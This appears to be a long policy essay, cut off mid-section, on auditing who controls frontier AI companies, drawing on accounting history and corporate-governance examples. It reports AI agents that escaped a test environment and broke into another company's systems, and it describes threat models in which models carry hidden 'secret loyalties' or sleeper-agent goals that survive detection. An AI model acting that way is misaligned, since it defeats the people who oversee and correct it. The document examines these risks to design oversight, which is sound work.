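# External Auditing Bodies as a Check on Power Concentration Inside AI Companies

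## Concentrated control in AI companies and what an outside audit can check

In an external audit, an outside body checks an organisation against stated rules and reports its conclusions to others. The most familiar example is the yearly audit of a company's accounts. Researchers have recently proposed similar checks for frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Most of these proposals concern the safety and security of the models. A less developed proposal is for auditors to also examine who controls the company, because of the risk of power concentration, in which one person or a small group can make major decisions, or direct the strongest AI systems, without anyone able to stop them. No AI company is known to have commissioned an audit of this kind, so anyone designing one has to borrow from existing safety assessments and from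 older forms of oversight in accounting, banking and law enforcement.

### Formal and effective control

Several groups share control of an ordinary company. Shareholders own it and elect a board of directors. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions. The chief executive runs the company through managers and staff. Staff rarely have a vote, but a chief executive who wants something improper done needs at least some of them to do it, and they can object, resign or report wrongdoing to the authorities.

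Formal control is power that comes from shares, votes, contracts, bylaws or a right to appoint directors. Effective control is power that someone exercises in practice, with or without formal rights. The difference may not show until there is a dispute. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The company then rehired him, the membership of the board changed, and he later regained a seat on it, as Fan and Nguyen recount in a law-review article on AI start-ups. An auditor who had read only the bylaws would have concluded that the directors controlled the chief executive.

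Anthropic, founded in 2021 by former OpenAI staff, has a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can remove directors and even the chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to TweakTown's *Anthropic's CEO confirms he can be fired as CEO*. Amodei told TIME in 2024 that the company's checks and balances make a crisis like OpenAI's much less likely. He may be right, but a power of removal is only formal until someone uses it against resistance. TIME also reported that many people were asking why new and largely untested corporate structures should be the main constraint on companies building advanced AI.

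### How AI could replace the people who can refuse

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest case for worrying about this in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). The paper is about a small group illegally seizing a state, which is far more extreme than a chief executive ignoring a board. But much of the mechanism it describes begins inside AI companies and would also help someone make a smaller grab for power.

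Even a dictator needs soldiers, civil servants and workers, and their reluctance to carry out unlawful or unethical orders has always limited what leaders can do. If AI systems come to surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, leaders who control a large workforce of them would no longer need the people who might refuse. One estimate is that by 2030 a developer could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of such a system, if each ran as efficiently as a human brain.

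They would not have to replace everyone, either. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview with the podcast host Filan, Davidson drew on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who holds that military coups succeed by convincing the armed forces that the outcome is already settled. On that view, it could be enough for a tenth of a country's military systems to be secretly loyal to the plotters, provided the rest did not intervene.

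One of the three routes to concentrated control that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to an institution's leaders. In their example, a developer builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any lawful instruction. Some engineers want the system to have ethical limits too, but management overrules them, arguing that such limits would harm productivity. The system will then carry out harmful instructions that no law forbids, which could include tampering with the next generation of models.

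The tampering they have in mind would create a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI model to serve a particular person or group. A chief executive could order an obedient AI workforce to build such a loyalty into the next models. Those models would pass it on to their successors, until models with the same secret loyalty were working in government or the military. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", models that conceal their true goals until they can act on them. In 2025 the authors thought it would still be very difficult to build a secret loyalty into a prominent model, because the training takes a lot of technical work and somebody would notice. But once AI systems do that work, the people who would have noticed will no longer be involved.

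Exclusive access means that only a few people can use the most capable models, and it can arise without any tampering. It can arise between companies, as rising costs leave fewer developers at the frontier and the leader keeps its best systems to itself. It can also arise within a company, which may limit employees' use of a dangerous model for good security reasons while its chief executive demands unrestricted, unmonitored use, perhaps citing productivity or legal liability. Senior people also influence who gets computing power. Once AI can develop AI, most human researchers will no longer need access for their work.

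Each of these routes can make another easier. An openly loyal workforce can insert secret loyalties into models, and a person with sole use of the best research models can insert them in ways that nobody else has the tools to find. A secretly loyal model could do poor work for everyone except the person it serves, which would in effect give that person exclusive access to its full capabilities.

### How hard would it be?

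The most serious difficulty for the idea of a coup run from inside a company is that a model's secret loyalty has to stay secret, possibly for years. Davidson told Filan that somebody might keep a copy of the model and examine it five years later with a new method. Employees may also have analysis tools that the plotters did not anticipate, and records of the training data exist. Davidson also pointed out that military equipment runs on many specialised systems, which contractors and security staff review, so loyalty in one general model would not automatically carry over to the weapons. Filan added that a company able to build a model with a hidden allegiance should worry that the model is also hiding goals of its own, in which case the plotters would be handing power to the model.

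Davidson replied that a company could have good evidence against that last possibility. It could teach a model to pass outsiders' tests while keeping its own, better tests out of the training. A company willing to deploy a model widely has also already accepted some risk of hidden goals, and adding a loyalty need not raise that risk much. Davidson granted that plotters would want to spread their systems faster than rivals spread theirs, and that fear of losing control of the systems would make them hesitate. When asked for the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, Davidson said about 10%, counting coups by heads of state as well as companies, but called the number "very made up", so it has little value as a forecast.

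The objection is strong against secret loyalties but much weaker against exclusive access, because exclusive access leaves no altered model to discover. It also depends on conditions that a company's leaders can change. Old models can be tested only if someone keeps them, and employees can notice tampering only while they have the access to do so. An outsider can check whether those conditions still hold.

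A leader powerful enough to be dangerous may also be powerful enough to remove safeguards. Forethought accepts that this could happen but gives several reasons for adopting them anyway. Nobody inside a company can cancel government oversight on their own. Removing other protections would harm people with enough influence to resist, and it is harder to justify removing a protection that barely reduces productivity. Many people who would take power if given the chance would never work to create that chance. An auditor could report the removal of a safeguard as a finding if the auditor had recorded it on an earlier visit.

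### Safeguards that an auditor could check

Several safeguards that Forethought recommends to developers leave records. A company can log all internal use of its models and review the logs against each user's duties. It can require several people's permission before anyone uses a model without guardrails, or allow such use only through a monitored interface. It can require more signatures for projects that use a lot of computing power. An auditor could check whether these rules exist, whether staff follow them and, most importantly, whether they bind the chief executive, since Forethought considers senior insiders the most significant threat.

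The same holds for how a company divides the work of building a model. Forethought proposes that different human teams control different stages of development, even after AI can do all of the work, and that more than one person review all the code. It also suggests taking a fingerprint of each finished model, a short string computed from the model's internal numbers, and storing it in several safe places. Anyone who recomputes the fingerprint later can see whether the model has changed, but not whether it already had a loyalty when the fingerprint was taken.

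Forethought also recommends that developers have strong, independent boards and share their most powerful capabilities with employees, board members, auditors and government bodies, so that no small group has a large private advantage. An auditor can find out who has access to which capabilities. Assessing whether a board is independent in practice takes more judgement, as OpenAI's experience illustrates.

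Auditing the models for secret loyalties is the hardest item on the list. Forethought says auditors would need the training data, the code and its history, and warns that they may still fail if the company's AI is much better than theirs. Some recommendations fall outside a company audit, such as buying military AI from several suppliers or barring governments from using AI for partisan purposes.

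### Exclusive access in 2026

When Forethought published its argument in April 2025, all three routes depended on AI far more capable than any that existed then, but the gap has since narrowed. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, reported that both companies hold models far more powerful than those they have released. The public had already seen one sign of this when an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old.

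More than two dozen sources told Mills that many employees no longer believe these models can be safely released. The models have been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. People inside and outside the companies are therefore debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and whether to train new ones at all. Under one option, the leading companies would keep the strongest systems to themselves and give outsiders only particular products built on them.

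OpenAI told Mills that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company is also responsible for how it uses models itself.

The sources' comments and the dispute over release are about safety, but the effect on access is what Forethought anticipated. Davidson had told Filan that AI companies would have exclusive access "by default", whereas a head of state would have to intervene to get it. When a company withholds a model from the public, even for excellent reasons, it decides who can use it. Mills does not report how many people at either company can use the unreleased models, or whether anyone reviews what senior executives do with them. A model open to a thousand employees under common rules presents a different problem from one open to five people without logs, and outsiders currently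 have little means of telling which case applies.

As a compromise between secrecy and public release, Forethought proposes that capabilities too dangerous for the public still go to several trusted parties, including auditors and more than one branch of government. Several of these parties would monitor how the capabilities are used.

### What company leaders have said

Leaders of these companies have acknowledged the problem. In 2017, OpenAI founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk, another founder, urging against a structure that would let him "become a dictator" if he chose to (Free Systems, *The Enlightened Absolutists*, 2026). In a television interview in November 2025, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and a few people were making the decisions about AI (Rogelberg, *Fortune*, 2025).

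Amodei made the most explicit statement in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of powerful AI. He ranked the actors who might misuse it to seize power, placing AI companies below the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, and undemocratic countries with large data centres. The companies control the computing power and know best how to use the models, and some could influence the tens or hundreds of millions of people they are in contact with every day. They mainly lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

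Amodei also argued that ordinary corporate governance is unlikely to be adequate, because its purpose is to protect shareholders and prevent common abuses such as fraud. He suggested that companies might publicly commit not to do certain things, such as privately building or stockpiling military hardware, or letting single individuals use large amounts of computing power in unaccountable ways. The second commitment is close to something an auditor could test, once somebody has defined "large" and "unaccountable".

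The source warrants some caution. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, observed that the essay's remedies fit Anthropic's market position as the safety-minded developer, but did not accuse Amodei of insincerity. The passage on AI companies is harder to read as marketing than the rest, since in it Amodei invites scrutiny of his own company. It is still only an opinion and a suggestion, and gives no one the right to inspect an AI company.

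### Evaluators, auditors, supervisors and monitors

Outside examination of companies takes several forms, which writers on AI do not always distinguish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers definitions for the AI field. An evaluation measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based examination that gives assurance that a company's information is accurate or that the company meets the applicable standards. The roles of supervisor and corporate monitor come from other industries, and they differ mainly in who sends them and who backs them.

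| Role | Who appoints it | What it checks, and against what | Who can compel the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Usually the developer, by agreement | A model or safeguard, often without a fixed pass mark | Nobody, beyond the terms of the agreement |
| External auditor | Usually the company, sometimes because a law requires it | The company's claims and conduct, against written audit criteria | A regulator or court, where a law gives the audit force; the auditor can only withhold approval |
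| Supervisor | The state | Every company of a certain kind, against law and regulation | The supervisor itself, through orders and penalties |
| Corporate monitor | A court or enforcement agency, or the company with its approval | One company after misconduct, against the terms of an order or settlement | The court or agency behind the appointment |

Evaluators already work with AI companies. Bank supervisors and corporate monitors are only precedents, since neither has overseen a frontier developer to address concentrated control. External auditors fall in between, because some laws have begun to call for audits of AI companies' safety frameworks. Here, "monitor" means a person or a firm, not the software that AI developers use to watch their AI agents and also call a monitor.

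Embedded evaluators, who come from outside a developer but work inside it with access close to an employee's, have the deepest access of any evaluators today. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes two early engagements. In the first, a staff member of METR, a non-profit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. Later, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating agents that had escaped a test environment and broken into another company's systems. The paper recommends that future assessments cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the restrictions on what those agents may do, and whether the models behave as their developers intend.

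All three subjects concern risks from models and the safeguards around them. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover four categories of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction. They do not list concentrated control inside the company as its own category, so an audit of who holds that control remains a proposal.

The gap is narrower when it comes to evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors governance records, figures on how the company allocates computing power, and interviews with staff. An audit of control would need much the same material, but to answer different questions. An evaluator studying the monitoring system asks whether it catches an AI agent that misbehaves. An auditor of control would also ask whether the system covers the chief executive's use of the models, and who has the authority to switch it off.

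## Writing the rules that the auditor checks against

An auditor may find that a chief executive can switch off the system that monitors a company's AI models, but the auditor can only judge whether this is a violation if there is a rule about who may do so. Schuett (2023) explains in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* that such rules, called audit criteria, must exist before the audit begins, and that they can apply to an AI model or to the way an organisation governs itself. In a financial audit, the criteria are accounting standards, such as US GAAP or the international IFRS. Without criteria, two auditors could read the same records and reach opposite conclusions, and the company could dismiss either one as an opinion.

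No recognised standard covers power concentration in AI companies. The closest precedent is in American accounting, where the law extended the audit from a company's figures to the procedures that produce them.

### How the law made internal controls auditable

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Section 404 requires the management of a listed company to assess every year whether its controls over financial reporting work, and to publish its conclusion. A control is any procedure that prevents or catches errors, such as a rule that two people sign every large payment. At larger companies, the external auditor must also give its own opinion on whether the controls work.

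The Act does not describe what good controls look like. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, therefore requires management to use a recognised framework. Most companies use the one from COSO, a committee of five accounting and finance associations. It has five components:

- the control environment, which includes the integrity of the leadership and the independence of the board
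- risk assessment, or working out what could go wrong
- control activities, which are the procedures themselves
- information and communication, so that people learn what they need to know in time
- monitoring, or continuing checks that the other components still work

A company with immaculate procedures can still fail under COSO if its board does not act independently of management.

Auditors call the most serious kind of flaw in a company's financial controls a material weakness. It means there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will miss a significant error in the accounts, even if no such error has occurred. If a company has even one material weakness, management cannot call the controls effective, and the auditor must issue an adverse opinion. Under a similar rule for power concentration, an auditor could report that a chief executive was able to direct the strongest models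 alone, without having to show that anyone had done so.

Under segregation of duties, one of the oldest controls, different people authorise, make and record a payment, so that a thief would need an accomplice. Forethought's proposal that separate teams handle separate stages of building a model rests on the same reasoning.

Management override, in which senior people set aside controls that bind everyone else, defeats this protection. At WorldCom the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, had staff record billions of dollars of running costs as investments, which made the company look profitable. The staff had no documents to support the entries, but they worked for Sullivan. Internal auditors under Cynthia Cooper uncovered the entries in 2002. American auditing standards now treat override as a risk at every company. Auditors have to examine accounting entries for signs of it, look for bias in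 management's estimates and ask for the business reason behind unusual transactions. They also have to treat any fraud by senior managers, however small the sum, as a sign of a material weakness.

Section 404 covers only financial reporting. Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, and newly listed companies normally make their first section 404 assessment in their second annual report, which for Anthropic would be the one for 2027. Its auditor will then test who can approve a payment, but section 404 does not require the auditor to test who can use an unreleased model without leaving a log.

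### A decision table for an AI company

The proposal to extend the method to control of an AI company needs its own definition of a serious flaw. A material weakness in control could mean a reasonable possibility that one person or a small group makes a major decision, or directs the company's strongest models, before anyone able to stop them finds out. The criteria then have to list the major decisions and the people who should be involved in each.

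Larkfield is an invented frontier developer. Its founder is the chief executive and chairs its seven-member board. The other directors are an early investor, four outsiders, and the company's president, who reports to the founder. Three of the outsiders form a safety committee. Larkfield's criteria might look like this.

| Decision | Proposes | Approves | Can veto | Can override | Must be told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
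| Releasing a model, or withholding it | Head of research | Chief executive | Safety committee | Full board, with written reasons | All directors; auditor |
| Internal use of the strongest models | User's manager | Two managers outside the user's reporting line | Head of security | Safety committee | Full board, quarterly; auditor |
| Giving one project over 5% of computing power | Project leader | Chief executive and finance chief together | Safety committee | Full board | Head of research; auditor |
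| Changing training or the model's behaviour rules | Training team | Leaders of two separate teams | Head of safety | Safety committee | All research staff; auditor |
| Making an exception to security rules | Person who needs it | Head of security | Head of internal audit | Nobody | Safety committee, within a day |
| Removing a director | Any shareholder | Shareholders, by a majority of votes | Nobody | Nobody | All shareholders; auditor |
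| Removing senior safety staff | Their manager | Chief executive | Safety committee | Full board | All directors; auditor |

An auditor can check such a table for gaps before testing anything. If one name appears under "proposes", "approves" and "can override", Larkfield has not separated the duties. The same is true if the second approver owes their job to the first, so the row on internal use requires managers from outside the user's reporting line.

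Each rule has to be exact enough that an auditor can tell when a company has broken it. Almost any company would pass the rule "Senior staff should not have undue access to powerful models." A usable version would be that nobody, including the chief executive, may use a model without its guardrails unless two people outside their reporting line have approved it in advance and the log shows who, when and for what purpose. The 5% threshold for computing power is arbitrary, but the auditor needs some number to check against.

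Internal use needs its own row because a company can do a great deal with a model it never sells. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) found that rules for such use appeared to be absent. They recommended written policies on who may use the most advanced systems and under what conditions, with tiers of access based on need, and a dedicated board to oversee the decisions. They wrote that such rules should address two dangers, the undetected accumulation of power and loss of control over the AI.

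The table should also cover withholding a model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic postponed its latest frontier model by six weeks to strengthen its protections against unauthorised hacking. Amodei said the delay could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Good criteria would let one person stop a release at once, since few people would want a company to need four signatures to pause something dangerous. But a delay also prolongs the period in which only insiders can have the model, so the criteria should require a separate decision on who may use it in the meantime.

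### Counting shares and counting power

At Larkfield, the row on removing a director undermines all the others. The company has 100 million shares. The founder owns 15 million, which carry ten votes each, and the other 85 million carry one vote each.

- Founder's share of the equity: 15 ÷ 100 = 15%
- Founder's votes: 15 million × 10 = 150 million
- All votes: 150 million + 85 million = 235 million
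- Founder's share of the votes: 150 ÷ 235 = 63.8%

With 63.8% of the votes, the founder can replace every director on the safety committee after its first veto. If shares that the founder sells drop to one vote each, the founder could sell more than a third of the holding and keep this power. The founder would lose the majority only when the holding fell to about 9.1 million shares, or 9.1% of the company.

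In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States had more than one class of shares, according to figures in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

A percentage of votes is still a poor measure of power. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, who used it in the 1960s to challenge weighted voting in local government, measures how often a voter makes the difference. The calculation has three steps:

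1. List every combination of voters that is large enough to win.
2. In each one, mark every voter whose departure would turn the win into a loss. Such a voter is critical.
3. Divide the number of times each voter is critical by the total for all voters.

Suppose three shareholders hold 49%, 49% and 2%, and a decision needs more than half of the votes. Call them A, B and C.

| Winning combination | Votes | Critical voters |
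|---|---|---|
| A and B | 98% | A, B |
| A and C | 51% | A, C |
| B and C | 51% | B, C |
| A, B and C | 100% | None |

Each shareholder accounts for two of the six times that a shareholder is critical, so each has a third of the power. The holder of 2% is as powerful as each holder of 49%, because any two of the three can win together and none can win alone.

At Larkfield the founder is critical in every winning combination, and nobody else is critical in any. So the founder's index is 100% and everyone else's is zero, however the other 85 million shares are distributed. An investor who bought a third of Larkfield would still have no power in an ordinary vote.

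The result depends on the voting rule as well as the holdings. Suppose removing a director takes two-thirds of all votes, the founder has 150 million votes, and the only other shareholders are three funds with 40, 25 and 20 million. The founder would need about 6.7 million more votes, which any one of the funds could supply. There would be seven winning combinations. The founder would be critical in all of them, and each fund would be critical only in the one where it was the founder's sole partner. The founder's index would fall to 70% and each fund's would rise to 10%. An auditor should therefore run the calculation separately for every kind of vote in the company's charter.

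### How OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta compare

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California had investigated the restructuring and allowed it on conditions. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) described the conditions as concessions to protect charitable assets and prioritize safety.

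The non-profit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of the business but can appoint and remove all of its directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). According to an opinion article, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Bracy, 2026), a special share would preserve that power even if the Foundation sold its whole stake. A body without shareholders therefore has formal control of OpenAI.

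In the decision table's row for model release, most columns have a name in them. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Chief executive Sam Altman, or someone he designates, decides whether the model is safe enough. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. On paper this is a real veto, and the agreement with California's attorney general backs it. But halting a release would not by itself stop OpenAI's staff from using the model, so the internal-use row needs a separate answer.

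The veto is less independent than it appears in the chart. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign site critical of the restructuring. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before a deadline in the agreement with California. They would need four more votes for a majority of the Foundation's board, all from directors who also govern the company. An auditor would want to know whether that board can reverse the committee's decisions. Those decisions are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how often the committee has refused anything.

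Formal control of Anthropic is split between the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the company's seven co-founders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share sale, states that the trust has the right to elect a majority of the board. The co-founders jointly own a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus, reports that the trust fills four of the seven board seats and the general vote fills the other three.

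In a general vote, the founders' joint share has a Banzhaf index of 100% and the public's shares have zero, just as at Larkfield. But no founder controls the joint share alone. Lichtenberg reports that if most of the founders cannot agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as those of ordinary shareholders. The joint share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. One person would have to win over several others to control its votes, which is a stronger safeguard than anything in Larkfield's charter.

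*Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reports that in early October, before the listing, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant and Amodei, the chief executive, could break ties. If the trust's three remaining directors had opposed the other three, Amodei's side would have won. The tie-break works like a second vote. On a full board of seven, each director has a seventh of the Banzhaf power, or 14%. With six directors and the tie-break, the chief executive has a third and each of the others has 13%. An auditor would check whether the trust has since filled the seat and whether the new charter kept the tie-break.

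Other limits on the trust are harder to assess. Its trustees choose their own successors, which protects them from shareholders but leaves nobody outside the trust to correct a bad choice. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Employees may be a useful check on founders who want too much power, but they also work for those founders. In October the trust agreement and a related voting agreement were not public, so an auditor would need to see both.

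The row for release decisions has a gap. Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) reports that, according to the filing, the trust has no authority over strategy or day-to-day management. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had found no explicit requirement that release decisions go to the board. The trust has more rights in the column for those who must be told. Since April 2026, Anthropic (2026) has given it regular briefings, the right to request an external review of the company's risk reports and the power to approve the reviewers. These rights would help the trust notice a problem, but to stop a release it would have to act through the directors it elects.

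Meta, which develops its own AI models, is the closest real counterpart to Larkfield. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, held about 61% of the votes in 2025 with less than 15% of the equity, because he owns shares with ten votes each. He can decide any ordinary shareholder vote alone (a Banzhaf index of 100%), and he can replace any director who objects to a release or to his own use of a model. Shareholders have proposed equal voting rights for years, but he can defeat the proposals.

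The Oversight Board, an outside body, can overrule Meta on individual posts. Its rulings bind the company and have led it to restore material it had taken down, according to one of the board's founding members in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*. The board's wider recommendations are not binding, and Meta is the board's only source of funding. The rulings do not cover any of the decisions in Larkfield's table, but they show that a founder with a majority of the votes will sometimes accept a binding outside decision, at least on a narrow question.

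### Box-ticking and informal power

Enron also had a written code of conduct, which restricted executives' private dealings with the company. In 1999 the board waived that restriction so that the finance chief, Andrew Fastow, could run partnerships that traded with Enron. The directors attached conditions, including reviews by other senior officers. An auditor with a checklist would have found an approval, a stated reason and a review procedure, even though the partnerships helped conceal the losses and debts that destroyed the company.

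Results under section 404 give further grounds for doubt. In 2012, the accounting researchers Sarah Rice and David Weber reported that only a minority of companies that had to correct their accounts because of weak controls had admitted to those weaknesses while the accounts were still wrong. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI audits could turn into a "checkbox exercise".

Lévesque (2026), in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, goes further and doubts that structure matters much. Lévesque compares Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and concludes that all three resolve tensions between mission and money in favour of financial interest, despite their different legal forms. That is a serious charge against the companies' claims about their missions, but it concerns what they pursue rather than how many people can stop them. A company that pursued only profit could still require six people to approve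 any unlogged use of its strongest model.

Better drafting can solve part of the problem. At Enron the waiver itself was the warning sign, so the criteria should require auditors to report every exception made for a senior executive, even if the board approved it. The criteria should also require evidence that a veto works. A safety committee that hasn't refused or changed anything in two years may have seen only good proposals, but the auditor still has reason to examine how those proposals reached it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures instead of accepting the company's, and to protect the criteria against gaming. One way to prevent gaming is to publish the rules but not which decisions the auditor will sample.

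Voting records can reveal some informal power. Suppose Larkfield's minutes show that the president and the early investor have never voted against the founder. The three hold 43% of the board's seats. If they always vote together, they need only one of the four outsiders to win, while the outsiders need all four of their votes to beat them. Treated as one voter in the Banzhaf calculation, the group is critical in 14 cases and each outsider in two, so the group has 14 of 22, or 64% of the power, and each outsider has 9%. This matters for the decision table because Larkfield's full board can override the safety committee. The calculation doesn't show whether the president and the investor vote with the founder because they fear the founder, because they think the founder has been right, or for some other reason.

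A company can also pass an audit by changing the rules. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, its main set of safety rules, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic largely removed that promise in a February 2026 rewrite. Its chief scientist said that unilateral commitments no longer made sense while competitors were racing ahead, according to Just Security. Anthropic (2026) lists four further versions by July.

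Some of these revisions strengthened oversight, including the one that gave the trust its rights over external review. A policy that nobody could revise would soon be useless. But an auditor who checked only for compliance with the latest version would have missed that the pause commitment was gone. The audit criteria should therefore stay fixed for the period under audit. Changing them should be a decision in the table like any other, and the auditor should report what the company removed.

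COSO's control environment is meant to cover what procedures miss by requiring a judgement about how leaders behave and whether the board stands up to them. Auditors have worked with that requirement for decades, and it is still the part on which two competent auditors are most likely to disagree. The hardest case for any written rule is a workforce that has learned what the founder wants. If nobody at Larkfield proposes anything the founder might refuse or objects to what the founder proposes, every entry in the decision table will be in order, and an auditor could learn of the problem only from the staff.

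## Choosing, paying and supervising the auditor

In most industries the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who reports bad news risks losing a client. This conflict of interest is worse in an audit of power concentration, because the people being examined control the company's budget. If Larkfield's staff tell an auditor that nobody dares to contradict the founder, the auditor has to put that in the report, which is harder if the founder chose the auditor and can choose a different one next year.

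### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited Enron from the mid-1980s until the company collapsed in 2001. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. The $52 million total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue. But Enron was by far the most important client of David Duncan, the Houston partner who led the audit, and his standing in the firm depended on keeping it.

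In February 2001 Andersen's partners met and decided to keep Enron as a client. According to notes of the meeting, they discussed how aggressive Enron's accounting was and that its fees to Andersen might reach $100 million a year.

Enron could have punished its auditor by giving the consulting work to another firm, and hardly anyone would have noticed. Dismissing the auditor would have drawn attention, because a listed company has to announce the dismissal and investors will ask why.

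Andersen did have an internal check, a group of technical experts who ruled on difficult accounting questions, but it failed because Enron could influence who reviewed its transactions. One of the experts, Carl Bass, objected to several of those transactions, and Andersen's Enron team overrode some of his advice. Enron complained about him, and in March 2001 Andersen took him off Enron matters.

Andersen staff shredded Enron documents in the autumn of 2001 as federal regulators began to investigate. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

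### The reforms after 2002

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which also introduced the section 404 audits of internal controls, tried to loosen the tie between auditor and client in several ways:

- An audit committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor, in place of management.
- The auditor may not keep the client's books, design its financial systems or sell it various other services. The committee has to approve any services that the law still allows.
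- The partner who leads the audit and the partner who reviews it must both hand over to colleagues after five years.
- A firm may not audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that audit within the past year. This gap is called a cooling-off period.

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that oversees the auditors. It writes auditing standards, inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years, and can fine a firm or bar it from the work. Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, so a company that objects to its decisions cannot withhold the money.

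In 2023, after firms had been subject to the reforms for two decades, its inspectors still reported that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so the figure overstates the failure rate across all audits.

The board has proved politically vulnerable. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish it and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The Senate left the measure out of the final budget law, and the board still existed at the start of 2026, but with less money.

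American law does not require companies to change their audit firm, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission have testified in favour of such a requirement, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Since 2016 the European Union has required a change, usually after ten years with the same firm. Changing firms ends a comfortable relationship, but the new firm starts out knowing much less about the company and still wants to keep it as a client.

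In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally altered the incentives of third-party auditors. That is a fair description of Sarbanes-Oxley. Having an audit committee choose the auditor is better than leaving the choice to the chief executive, but the company still pays. At Larkfield it would be little better, since the founder can replace the whole committee.

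### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, joined the country's main share index in 2018. In June 2020 it admitted that €1.9 billion, supposedly held in Asian bank accounts, probably did not exist. EY, one of the four big accounting firms left after Andersen's collapse, had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade.

European law by then limited the other services an auditor could sell to a client, and required rotation of both partners and firms. These rules restricted an auditor's ties to its client, but did not address what went wrong at Wirecard, where the auditor accepted the client's claims without checking them adequately. The *Financial Times* reported that for three years EY relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee, and did not ask a bank in Singapore directly whether it held the money.

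A second firm, KPMG, did better after Wirecard's supervisory board hired it in late 2019 to investigate press allegations. In April 2020, it reported that it could not verify large parts of the company's past profits. KPMG had a narrow question to answer and no earlier opinions of its own to defend.

The German state also handled Wirecard badly. In 2019 its financial regulator temporarily banned investors from betting against the company's shares and filed a criminal complaint against two *Financial Times* journalists who had reported on it. Any proposal for a government to appoint AI auditors has to account for the risk that the government will side with a national champion.

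In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of listed companies and other businesses of public interest. It also fined five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000 each. The fine was trivial for a firm of EY's size, and the ban was the more serious penalty. A 2021 German law had already ended the extensions that let a company keep the same audit firm beyond ten years.

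### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when clients no longer choose or pay their auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996 the state's High Court had required heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. An audit firm visited each plant three times a year, measured pollutants in its air and water, and reported to the pollution regulator.

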